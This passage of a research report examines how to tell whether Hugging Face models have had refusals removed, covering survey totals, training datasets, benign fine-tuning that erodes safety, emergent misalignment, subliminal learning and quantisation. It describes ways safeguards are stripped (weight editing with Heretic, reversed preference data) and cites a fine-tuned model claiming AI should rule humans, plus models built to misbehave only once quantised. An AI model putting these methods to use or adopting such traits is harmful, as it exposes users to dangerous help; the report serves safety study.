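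According to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023), the mark is instead meant to spare users violent and sexual content that they didn't ask for. Users can propose adding it to someone else's model card, but the owner has to accept the change. Visitors can click through the warning or turn it off permanently in their settings.

Users report policy violations through a separate feature, a flag button that opens a discussion on the repository's page. If the community flags a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible, asking for restrictions on who can download it, asking the owner to make it private, or disabling access, but its list of options doesn't include adding the mark.

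Lin and colleagues' reading has some basis, since some marks result from moderation by Hugging Face staff, who have asked owners to add them. In *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, staff member giadap gave explicit content as the reason and linked to the content policy. In *add NFAA tag*, giadap said the aim was to prevent other users from seeing "un-requested sexualized content". But both requests were about sexual material, and neither mentions refusals.

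This fits how the company describes its policy. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presents consent as the policy's core value, including consent to what users see. The restricted categories quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, an archived record from May 2026, include hate speech, harassment, terrorist content and any sexual content involving minors. These are all kinds of content, which is a separate matter from whether a model refuses harmful requests.

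It is less clear how Hugging Face applies its policy to uncensored models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, while thousands of others stayed online even though their makers advertise that the safeguards are gone.

An adult-content mark doesn't establish whether a model's refusals are missing. A model fine-tuned on erotic fiction may deserve the mark and still refuse to write malware, while a coding model with its refusals edited out may have nothing on its page that needs a warning. The mark also appears on contentmoderator, a small Hugging Face model tagged for content moderation, adult-content classification and safety, although its evident purpose is to help people filter such material.

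The mark could still be weak statistical evidence if uncensored models carried it more often than others. Checking this would require comparing the 16.5% with the mark's frequency among the 5,506 models in the same pool that UFinder didn't label uncensored. If the two shares were similar, the mark would provide no information about refusals. The result would apply only to this pool, which the researchers assembled partly by searching for "NSFW" (not safe for work) and "lewd". Models found that way are more likely than most to carry an adult-content warning.

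### Models that no keyword finds

A classifier can only label the candidates that the search returns. Even if GPT-5 had labelled all 17,727 candidates perfectly, we would learn nothing from those labels about the rest of the Hub, which has over 3 million models by Hugging Face's count.

If one in 200 of the others answers harmful requests although its record contains none of the search terms, that would be about 15,000 models, more than 10a Labs found in total. If the rate were one in 10,000, there would be only about 300, and the survey would be nearly complete. The pool of candidates would look the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

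Some researchers have looked beyond keyword searches. 10a Labs collected every model from 15 prolific makers, which could pick up models without telltale words. But those makers were known because they publish uncensored models openly, so the group would not include anyone who does so quietly. Lin and colleagues added search results for 41 mainstream model names, a directory's list of uncensored models and the models behind some suspicious applications. Even so, keyword searches returned 15,732 of their 17,104 models, or 92%.

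People who copy models can bias the pool further toward models openly advertised as uncensored. Triangle104, an account with 936 of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs survey, chose models to convert by looking for uncensoring keywords in their metadata. Openly advertised models can therefore appear many times in the results, which makes the search look more thorough than it is.

The words uploaders use also change. Heretic, a program released in late 2025, suppresses a model's refusals with a single command, and by early 2026 it accounted for 54% of the new originals that 10a Labs counted. Sokhansanj had finished collecting data before then, and "heretic" isn't among the 18 search terms. The same search today would miss a Heretic model unless its uploader had also used an older term such as "abliterated". Sokhansanj acknowledges that the search may have missed some models with unfamiliar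 names, but it is impossible to estimate how many from the search results.

Estimating how many uncensored models lie outside the pool requires testing a random sample of the models there. The sample has to be fairly large. If a researcher tested 300 models and found none uncensored, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, or 30,000 out of 3 million models. Lowering that limit to 3,000 models would require testing about 3,000 and again finding none. At Lin and colleagues' estimate of ten minutes per installation, installing them would occupy one machine for three weeks, plus the time to run the prompts. Neither keyword survey included such a sample.

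### Why the totals differ

The published totals are of the same order of magnitude, but they count different things.

| Source | Data up to | How a repository gets into the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | UFinder labels it uncensored; some are plain pretrained models | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | It matches one of 18 terms and generates text | 8,608 |
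| 10a Labs | March 2026 | GPT-5 accepts it; 178 are datasets | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | It is tagged abliterated, uncensored or heretic | Over 6,500 |

The totals in the table do not rise with date, so date is not the main reason they differ. The latest total is the smallest, largely because it covers only three terms. Lin and colleagues' total is two months older than Sokhansanj's but about a third higher, probably partly because they used search terms for sexual content and included pretrained models. The extra sources in their pool would also have added some.

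Quantised copies have the largest effect. They make up about three quarters of Lin and colleagues' total. In the 10a Labs survey, compressed copies are 67% of the model repositories, an average of 2.4 for each original. Sokhansanj doesn't separate copies from originals, but found GGUF files in at least 4,609 repositories, or 53.5%.

Without these, Sokhansanj's total falls to at most 3,999 and 10a Labs's to 4,018 originals and merges. The two totals are close by coincidence. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 originals a month from January 2024 until Heretic appeared. At that rate, its survey would have contained about 1,800 originals by the time Sokhansanj stopped collecting, fewer than half of the 3,999. Sokhansanj's figure is higher because it also includes models from 2023, merges, copies in formats other than GGUF, and anything else that matched the broad search terms. The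 10a Labs count reached a similar total only because people then began publishing about 338 originals a month.

Counts also include models that are no longer online. Triangle104's profile and all of its models were gone from Hugging Face by the time 10a Labs published, so anyone who repeated the survey then would have found 936 fewer copies from that account.

The total for originals and merges is the better guide to how often people remove a model's refusals, since a copy in a new file format involves no new decision about safety. The larger totals, which include these copies, are the better guide to how easily a user can find a version that runs on a home computer.

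## Training datasets as evidence

A model card that never mentions refusals may still name the model's training data. This can be better evidence than the uploader's description, because anyone can open a public dataset and see what the model learned to imitate. Researchers find the datasets listed in the record, decide what kind of data each one contains, and work out how training on it would teach a model to respond to a harmful request.

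Lin and colleagues sort datasets into three classes. De-aligned datasets have had refusals filtered out. Toxic datasets contain harmful content, such as racist abuse or answers to criminal requests. Moderated datasets, which the researchers call "censored", had harmful content removed or were written to teach safe answers.

Toxic and de-aligned data affect a model differently. A toxic dataset that pairs harmful requests with full answers trains a model directly to comply. A de-aligned dataset may contain only ordinary questions and their answers, with no harmful requests or refusals. The model's response to a harmful request then depends much more on its earlier training.

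### Two models and their datasets

The model card for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B does not mention safety, but it lists the dataset toxic-dpo-v0.1. In *ToxicHermes*, the uploader, joey00072, describes the model only as that dataset plus a parent model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. Lin and colleagues infer from the dataset that the model is uncensored.

The same card also has the tags "dpo" and "rlhf", short for direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning from human feedback. These methods only push a model towards whichever answers are marked as better in the data, and in toxic-dpo-v0.1 those are the harmful ones. A reader could still take the tags as signs of a censored model, because Lin and colleagues count both methods among the safety processes that identify one.

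The card also gives the training settings, which few uploaders do. Training ran for 200 steps. If it used a single processor, each step processed 16 pairs of answers, which makes this a short run of about 3,200 pairs, counting repeats.

The model rarely refused in Lin and colleagues' tests, and two language models rated its answers 4.84 and 4.87 out of 5 for harmfulness. These results confirm the label, but they don't show that the dataset caused the behaviour, because Lin and colleagues say the parent model was already uncensored. Separating the dataset's effect from the parent's would require the parent's results on the same prompts.

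Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9 is their example of a model trained on de-aligned data. Its makers were fairly open about their aim. In the original card, which TheBloke's *Nous Capybara 7B v1.9* reproduces with a quantised copy, they advertise "novel unalignment techniques" and a training set of roughly 20,000 conversations. The project's lead also published a preview version, and LDJnr wrote in *Nous-Capybara-7B V1.9 Preview (V2 Coming around Christmas!)* that it should be "even better at avoiding censorship".

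The datasets the makers used are harder to establish. Lin and colleagues name Capybara, Pure-Dove and LessWrong-Amplify-Instruct. The model's own page, NousResearch's *Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9* (2023), lists these and Verified-Camel. TheBloke's copy lists Verified-Camel but not Capybara. The model's card was edited several times between October and December 2023, so the copy probably preserves an earlier list.

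The discrepancy matters little here, because all three lists include Pure-Dove and LessWrong-Amplify-Instruct, which are both de-aligned according to the study. It would matter if only one dataset suggested that a model was uncensored and the copy omitted that dataset. A researcher who read only the copy would then have no reason to suspect the model.

The parent, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had no refusal training to undo, so the 20,000 conversations only had to teach the model to converse without teaching it to refuse. The same data might have had a much weaker effect on a chat model that already refused reliably.

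### How researchers label datasets

Lin and colleagues found 1,309 datasets through the metadata of their 17,104 models. To make reference labels, they searched the dataset descriptions for terms associated with missing safeguards and for terms such as "RLHF", "human preference" and "moderation". This gave 190 candidates. Two security professionals then spent three days reading the metadata for statements that a dataset was uncensored, that its makers had cleaned or filtered it, or that it contained harmful content.

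The researchers kept the 171 datasets on which both readers agreed: 39 de-aligned, 50 toxic and 82 moderated. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91. This high score means only that the readers understood the descriptions in the same way. They didn't read the data itself, so both could have accepted the same false description.

The candidates were also easier to label than most datasets, because each had a revealing term in its description and the researchers dropped the disputed ones. UFinder assigns every dataset to one of the three classes, even if it fits none of them, as with a collection of school mathematics problems. It labelled 161 datasets de-aligned, 398 toxic and the remaining 750 moderated. Many of those 750 presumably contain ordinary text that nobody moderated.

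Even a truthful description may give only a rough idea of a dataset's contents. Of the 161 de-aligned datasets, 36 had alignment-related conversations removed, according to their descriptions, and 53 were merges of other de-aligned datasets. The origin of the other 72 is unknown. Lin and colleagues also found eight filtering scripts used to make 12 datasets. These scripts delete any conversation that contains a listed phrase, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot" or "adhere to ethical guidelines". A filter like this misses refusals that are worded differently, and it could delete a harmless conversation about business ethics.

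The toxic datasets have more varied origins. Language models generated 55 of them, and their makers collected 28 from sources such as Reddit, role-play forums and chatbot services. Another 28 are merges or subsets of earlier toxic datasets. A story scraped from a role-play forum and a set of answers to criminal requests would both count as toxic, although only the answers directly train a model to comply with such requests.

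In an appendix, Lin and colleagues examined 500 responses from each of ten datasets. They counted refusals using the same 227 phrases as in their model tests, and had GPT-4o judge whether each response was toxic.

| Label | Datasets checked | Average refusals per 500 responses | Average toxic responses per 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-aligned | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Toxic | 2 | 96.5 | 376 |
| Moderated | 7 | 58 | 15 |

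The toxicity results support the labels well, even with so few datasets. About 75% of the responses in the toxic datasets were toxic, against 3% in the moderated ones. The zero refusals are much weaker evidence, because they come from a single dataset and the check was partly circular. The researchers took the 227 phrases from the scripts that makers use to create de-aligned datasets, so data filtered with one of those scripts would pass even if it still contained refusals worded differently.

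The toxic datasets also contained more refusals than the moderated ones (19% against 12%), possibly because some toxic datasets store refusals as examples of what the model should avoid. Counting refusals therefore isn't enough to tell whether a dataset will teach a model to comply or refuse.

### How many models list their data

Only 637 of the 11,598 models labelled uncensored, or 5.5%, list any dataset. Most of the others are quantised copies, whose makers did no training. Among the 1,620 models that the researchers traced to training or fine-tuning, the share rises to about 39%. Weight-edited models need no training dataset, so a researcher can learn nothing about them from an empty dataset field.

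The 637 models list 719 different datasets. UFinder labelled only 559 datasets de-aligned or toxic in total, so at least 160 of the 719 had neither label. The study nevertheless attributes all 637 models to toxic or de-aligned training. One of them, SpydazWeb AI, lists 47 datasets, including material on medicine, programming and sexual role-play.

A few datasets also strongly influence the results. Capybara alone appears in the records of 87 models, so a mistake in its label could affect all of them, and even more models if a method passes dataset labels on to derivatives.

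### How the same text can teach refusal or compliance

A preference dataset stores two answers to each request, with one marked as better. In a record from one published safety dataset, the user asks how to use heroin. The preferred answer is a refusal with a warning that the drug is highly addictive and can kill. If the other answer gives instructions, the record contains harmful text, but training on it as intended makes the model less likely to produce such text.

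Direct preference optimisation compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point. For each answer, it measures how much training has raised or lowered the logarithm of the answer's probability. Let m be the change for the preferred answer minus the change for the other answer. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(βm)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β is a setting that scales the comparison. ToxicHermes used β = 0.1.

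Before training, m is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 5 and lowers that of the instructions by 5, m is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. If someone then swaps the marks so that the instructions become the preferred answer, m for the same model becomes −10 and the loss is 1.31. Training would now make the instructions more likely and the refusal less likely, although every word in the record is the same.

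You can't tell from searching a dataset for harmful text whether a model was trained to refuse harmful requests or to comply with them. An uploader can reverse a safety dataset by swapping its preferred and rejected answers, or can discard the refusals and train only on the harmful answers. Either way, the `datasets` field on the model card would be the same as if the dataset had been used as intended.

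Safety researchers use such data to make models both safer and more harmful. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first made a safer version and a more harmful version of the same model. They made the safer one with preference training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They trained the harmful one on 3,000 examples from the unsafe parts of BeaverTails and Aegis, which other researchers had published for safety alignment and content moderation. Moving a model's weights further in the harmful direction consistently made it less safe.

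A researcher who sees BeaverTails on a model card therefore needs to know which answers the uploader used and how. The training method, the card text and the model's name can help. The uploader of ToxicHermes used preference training with a dataset that marks harmful answers as preferred, and the word "Toxic" in the name is consistent with that training. If a card lists BeaverTails and explains nothing else, the dataset isn't enough to firmly label the model censored or uncensored.

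### Models that lose refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that a model trained on clean data does not always keep its parent's refusals. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they weakened models' safeguards by fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used, non-malicious instruction datasets.

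Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that the cause is less the content of the data than the change in behaviour it requires. Training a model on helpful answers to harmless questions that it would otherwise refuse teaches it to answer them, and it may then also refuse fewer harmful requests.

To test this, the researchers built a dataset called SafeOff from ordinary question-and-answer pairs in a cleaned version of Alpaca. They used a search to rewrite the questions so that a particular model was more likely to refuse them, and kept the original, harmless answers. They discarded the 8.7% of pairs in which a safety classifier flagged the question or the answer.

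They then used a second classifier, Llama Guard, to audit SafeOff and four comparison datasets, and fine-tuned three chat models on each dataset. After 300 training steps, a language model scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The table gives the average scores on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

| Training data | Examples flagged as harmful | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
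|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-LAT, harmful answers | 100.0% | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |
| Ordinary cleaned Alpaca | 0.6% | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Alpaca Top-100, selected as risky | 0.0% | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| AOA, an earlier fine-tuning test set | 5.0% | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| SafeOff | 0.0% | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |

These results support treating openly harmful training data as evidence that a model is uncensored, since that data produced by far the most harmful models. They also show that a dataset can pass a content audit and still weaken refusals considerably. SafeOff and Alpaca Top-100 both had no flagged examples, but SafeOff weakened refusals much more. On two further sets of harmful requests, SafeOff again weakened refusals more than any other dataset without openly harmful answers.

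The loss was specific to harmful requests. On 200 ordinary questions kept out of training, the Llama-3.1-8B model refused 3.5% after SafeOff training, compared with 3.0% before. Someone who used it only for everyday tasks would probably not notice the change.

A smaller experiment supports the explanation. The researchers inserted alarming keywords into harmless questions but kept the helpful answers. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the questions when four keywords were in a block at the end, and 91% when the same keywords were scattered through the text. After training on the block version, the model answered only 5% of AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 69% after training on the scattered version. The model could apparently learn to ignore the last few words of a question, which didn't work when the keywords were scattered. Each result comes from a single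 training run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

In another test, the team wrote four versions of the same 100 questions. Before training, the model refused 6% of the questions in the mildest version and 88% in the strongest. After training, its harmfulness score rose from 1.07 with the mildest version to 2.03 with the strongest, even though the answers were the same in all four. Whether a dataset will weaken refusals therefore depends partly on which of its questions the model would already refuse, and a reader can't tell this from the text alone.

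SafeOff is an artificial dataset designed to cause this problem. Ordinary cleaned Alpaca barely affected the same three models, so the study gives little reason to suspect a model just because it lists Alpaca. However, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on only 100 harmless examples raised compliance with harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7%.

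Guo and colleagues also disagree with earlier work about which examples matter. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, selected 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in their effect on the model. According to *Follow the Gradient*, training on these raised compliance with harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Guo and colleagues found that random examples did about as much damage as the selected ones.

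Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. Guo and colleagues trained at least some of their models to refuse using a dataset called Align-10k, and this training may be less robust than a large company's safety training. They also found that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reduces the early loss of refusals. Wang, Hu and colleagues used LoRA in several of their experiments. Uploaders rarely document such details, so a model described as "fine-tuned on Alpaca" could have lost anywhere from almost none to a large share of its refusals.

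The problem also affects audio models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned three of them on harmless recordings selected for their proximity to harmful material. The jailbreak success rate rose from single digits to as high as 87.12%.

### Scoring individual training examples

If some harmless examples do more damage than others, a score for each example would be more informative than a label for the whole dataset. Wang, Zhang and colleagues calculated such scores using their safer and more harmful versions of a model. They subtracted the original model's weights from those of each version to get two directions of change, one towards safety and one towards danger.

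For each training example, the method calculates how one small training step would change the model's weights. It then measures how far this change points in the danger direction and subtracts how far it points in the safety direction. It does this separately for each part of the network and adds up the results. A high total means the example moves the model more towards the harmful version than the safer one.

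To test the scores, the researchers ranked 5,000 examples from Dolly and 5,000 from Alpaca and split each ranking into five groups of 1,000. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group and measured the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer. The table gives the results for scores based on the BeaverTails danger direction.

| Model and data | Highest-risk group | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest-risk group |
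|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71% | 29% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 51% | 19% | 19% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 80% | 57% | 37% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 66% | 27% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45% | 15% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 30% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Two models, each fine-tuned on a different set of 1,000 examples from the Dolly dataset, could answer 71% and 3% of harmful requests respectively. A dataset label doesn't distinguish between them unless the uploader also states which examples they used.

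Looking for unsafe content is still a reasonable way to find the worst examples in a supposedly harmless dataset, but a poor way to rank the rest. For comparison, the researchers ranked the same examples with a reward model, a program trained to rate how safe a text is. The average gap between its highest-risk and lowest-risk groups was 44 percentage points, close to the new method's 50. But the reward model put all five groups in the correct order in only one of six tests, while the new method did so in ten of twelve.

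Rankings from Qwen3-8B also correctly ordered the groups for a Llama model and two larger Qwen models. This suggests that someone could score popular public datasets once and publish the results for others to use. But the compliance rates did not transfer. The Llama model still answered 28% of harmful requests after training on the group with the lowest Qwen scores.

Other ranking methods use different signals. *Follow the Gradient* describes DataShield, which finds a direction inside the model that separates compliant responses from refusals, then ranks documents by how far they shift the model along it. All these methods require the training examples, and the scores that Wang, Zhang and colleagues calculate also require a model's weights. The methods could therefore help assess a public dataset, but not a private one or one that a model card describes only as "custom data".

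### Traits that a content check can miss

Fine-tuning can also change a model's general behaviour in ways that its training data doesn't suggest. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time. For example, it claimed that AI should rule over humans.

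The researchers also trained a model on similar examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class. That model did not develop the same broad behaviour. The code alone was evidently not enough to cause it, and a scanner that checks only for security flaws would not distinguish the two datasets.

This differs from becoming uncensored. The model trained on insecure code still refused harmful requests much more often than one the researchers had trained to comply with them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also separates the two problems, with a benchmark that covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and reports refusals separately. It compares each fine-tune with its parent and a harmless control, so that existing faults don't count as effects of the new training.

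Recent experiments have reproduced emergent misalignment with other narrow subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medicine, finance or sports data with 168 questions outside the training subject, taking eight answers to each. The share of answers judged misaligned was 26.8% for medicine, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports. Such percentages need some caution, because a different judge or cutoff can substantially change the rate for identical answers, according to work cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

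Subliminal learning is even harder to detect from content. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the filtered lists. The student named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. Misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

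The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Their weights then have closely related structures, so imitating even unrelated outputs can move the student towards the teacher. In the experiments, the trait generally did not transfer between models with different origins.

This condition makes the risk easier to assess if the record names the model that generated the data. The tags on ToxicHermes include "gpt4", "synthetic data" and "distillation", which suggests that GPT-4 wrote some of the data used to train it or its parent. Subliminal learning is unlikely here because ToxicHermes descends from Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has a different origin from GPT-4. The risk would be greater if someone fine-tuned a Llama chat model on text from an uncensored version of the same model. Filtering the text for harmful content might not remove that risk, and the usual `datasets`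 entry would not show that the text came from a related model.

### What a dataset list can tell a researcher

Different kinds of training data justify different changes in confidence that a model is uncensored. The table assumes that the record is accurate and that the researcher has no test results for the model.

| Listed training data | Effect on the probability that the model answers harmful requests | Most important thing to check |
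|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with compliant answers as the target | Raises it greatly | Whether the uploader reversed or filtered the data |
| De-aligned conversations | Raises it, especially if the parent never had refusal training | The parent model |
| Safety preference data used as intended | Lowers it | Whether later training weakened the refusals |
| Ordinary data with no harmful content | May raise it slightly or considerably, if the parent refused | The training method and amount |
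| Stories or role-play with adult content | Raises it for similar content, less clearly for other requests | Whether the examples include harmful requests |

Even the first row has exceptions. The hosting site Featherless reports in *Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 8B v1 abliterated Uncensored Toxic DPO* (2025) that this model "remains highly censored" in testing, although its maker fine-tuned it on a version of the toxic-dpo dataset. A vendor's brief verdict is weak evidence, but the case is a reason not to treat a toxic dataset as proof that a model is uncensored, even when the model's name includes the word "Uncensored".

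The amount of training is one reason results differ. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000, the final safety score of Qwen3-8B fell from 3.8 to −0.3. The decline can be sudden. In a run on Dolly, the score fell slowly from about 5 to 4, then dropped below 1 even though the weights were changing more slowly by then. A list that names only the dataset doesn't show whether the uploader stopped training before or after such a drop.

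Mixing datasets makes the outcome harder to predict. Wang, Hu and colleagues varied the share of SafeOff examples in a training set of 1,000. The model answered 11% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase when the share was 10%, and 94% when it was 100%. Most of the rise came above a share of 70%. But when they kept all 1,000 SafeOff examples and added up to 2,000 ordinary ones, the rate stayed at 79% or higher in all but one mixture. The number of damaging examples may matter more than their share. To judge SpydazWeb AI, with its 47 datasets, a researcher would need to know how much of each the maker used.

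The order of the training datasets matters too. Guo and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning left much of the model's internal refusal signal intact, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it. A few safety examples could restore the refusals. Training on safety data first and ordinary data second might therefore produce a less cautious model than the reverse order. The `datasets` field lists the datasets but not the order in which they were used.

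The dataset field may also omit training that happened before or after the uploader's own work. A model fine-tuned on a harmless dataset may still be uncensored if an earlier uploader had already removed the parent's refusals. Similarly, a toxic dataset used to train the parent may matter less if someone later trained its descendant to refuse again.

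## What a model inherits from its parent

If a parent model has already lost its refusals, fine-tuning it on harmless data is unlikely to bring them back. The parent's label is therefore useful evidence about the child, but its value depends on how the uploader made the child. The label is better evidence if the uploader quantised the parent, which is meant to preserve its behaviour, than if they edited its weights to suppress refusals.

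Lin and colleagues compared parent and child models on the same 55 harmful prompts. Compliance is again the share of answers with no known refusal phrase, and GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5.

| Method | Parents' compliance | Children's compliance | Parents' harm score | Children's harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantising and pruning | 71.9% | 68.1% | 4.47 | 4.39 |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% | 3.83 | 4.03 |
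| Training and fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% | 1.71 | 4.43 |
| Weight editing | 12.5% | 68.0% | 1.52 | 4.32 |

The sample had only 12 children per method, and all 48 came from models that UFinder had labelled uncensored. The fine-tuning row therefore describes fine-tunes that already looked uncensored, not fine-tunes in general. Even if only one fine-tune in a hundred lost its refusals, a sample chosen this way could show a jump from 21% to 78%.

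The choice of sample also limits the first row. An uncensored copy will usually have an uncensored parent, so these 12 pairs can't show whether a copy of a censored model keeps its refusals.

### Weight edits and fine-tunes

Weight editing is the simplest case, because people do it to change the label. The parents in that row had the lowest compliance of all, presumably because people have little reason to strip refusals from a model that rarely refuses. A researcher who gave a weight-edited model its parent's "censored" label would nearly always be wrong. The edit is better evidence than the parent's label, although the edited models still refused about a third of the prompts.

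Fine-tunes are harder to judge because people make them for many purposes. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google chat model. They trained one to refuse jailbreaks and the other to grade medical prompts by how harmful they were. The parent refused 28.7% of jailbreak prompts, the copy trained to refuse them 88.0%, and the medical grader 0.8%.

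The second child model had learned to give grades, so its failure to refuse doesn't mean it gave harmful help. Still, the two models shared a parent whose refusal rate was a poor guide to either of them. Both had also trained on data about safety, so a researcher with only that description of the data couldn't have told them apart.

A company can also release a fine-tune with weak refusals without presenting it as uncensored. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by fine-tuning a Qwen model on text from the much larger DeepSeek R1. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* included this fine-tune among its five unmodified models. The fine-tune complied with 39% of unsafe requests, while the other four models complied with 18% or less.

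An uncensored parent is probably better evidence about a fine-tune than a censored one. Ordinary training data can remove refusals by accident, but it usually contains little that teaches a model to refuse. Someone can still add refusals on purpose, as the Gemma model trained on jailbreaks shows, so a fine-tune of an uncensored parent may be censored. For most fine-tunes, the training data and the uploader's stated aim should count for more than the parent's label.

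### Quantised copies

Quantising an uncensored model evidently doesn't restore many refusals. In a 4-bit copy, each weight is rounded to one of sixteen values, so the copy is close but not identical to the original. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the copies' compliance was 3.8 percentage points lower than their parents', or about two of the 55 prompts per model. Sokhansanj found that a 5-bit copy was the second most compliant of 20 modified models.

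However, quantisation can remove refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quantised copies of six models with their originals, or with the most precise copy available. Most of the copies were in GGUF, where the number after "Q" gives the approximate number of bits per weight. The rest used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods. A language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

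| Format | Copies tested | Largest change in refusal rate, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 points |

On the study's separate measure of direct refusals, the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B lost 68 points and the AWQ copy lost 62. The losses were smaller for Llama-3.2-3B (21 to 23 points) and Mistral-7B (12 to 16 points). The largest models in the study had about 7 billion parameters, and much larger ones may be less fragile.

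The quantization format matters even when the number of bits is the same. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The standard 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B made with mlx-lm, software for Apple hardware, complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. The equivalent copy of Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on those prompts. But when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the Qwen copy continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% for the original. Copies of the same two models in Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, showed neither shift.

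Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise changed behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of the estimated shift. The effect therefore depends on which weights the program rounds up or down, and nobody can tell that from a label such as "4-bit".

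At 8 bits the overall rates didn't change significantly, but the verdicts on between 3% and 10% of prompts switched from harmful to harmless or the reverse. These switches roughly cancelled out. A tester who tried only a few prompts on an 8-bit copy could easily mistake them for an overall change in its refusals.

An average over many models can hide changes in the same way. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often models mistakenly refuse safe requests. The average rate was 18.6% for the original models and 19.1% for their 4-bit versions, but the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. No change at 8 bits was statistically significant.

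Most quantised copies that researchers come across are in the safer formats. Of the 8,644 in Lin and colleagues' study, 5,595 used K-quants, the GGUF family that includes Q4_K_M. Another 1,754 used EXL2, which Kadadekar didn't test, and only 601 used AWQ or GPTQ. But K-quants also include 2-bit and 3-bit versions, and one repository may hold several versions that refuse at different rates.

Any faithful quantised copy of an uncensored model can reasonably inherit the "uncensored" label. An 8-bit copy of a censored model, or a GGUF copy of at least Q4_K_M quality, can usually inherit the "censored" label, although one of the six Q4_K_M copies failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks. An AWQ, GPTQ, 2-bit or 3-bit copy of a small censored model needs its own test.

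Quantisation is not always faithful to the parent model. Some methods also fine-tune the model, and *Q-resafe* (2025) covers cases in which the fine-tuning data consists of harmful instructions and harmful answers. Kaya also cites researchers who built models that behaved well at full precision but misbehaved once quantised. The metadata could describe such a model simply as "quantized".

### Why most uncensored repositories are copies

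Compressed versions make up 74.5% of the models that Lin and colleagues labelled uncensored. Almost all are quantised copies, but three are pruned, meaning that someone removed parts of the network to make it smaller. Codestral-21B-Pruned, for instance, lacks two layers that its parent had.

Users have different hardware and software, so a popular model can have copies in several sizes and formats. Making a copy requires no training data or knowledge of how refusals work. The 10a Labs survey found 2.4 compressed copies for each original. Three accounts made 52% of the copies: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364).

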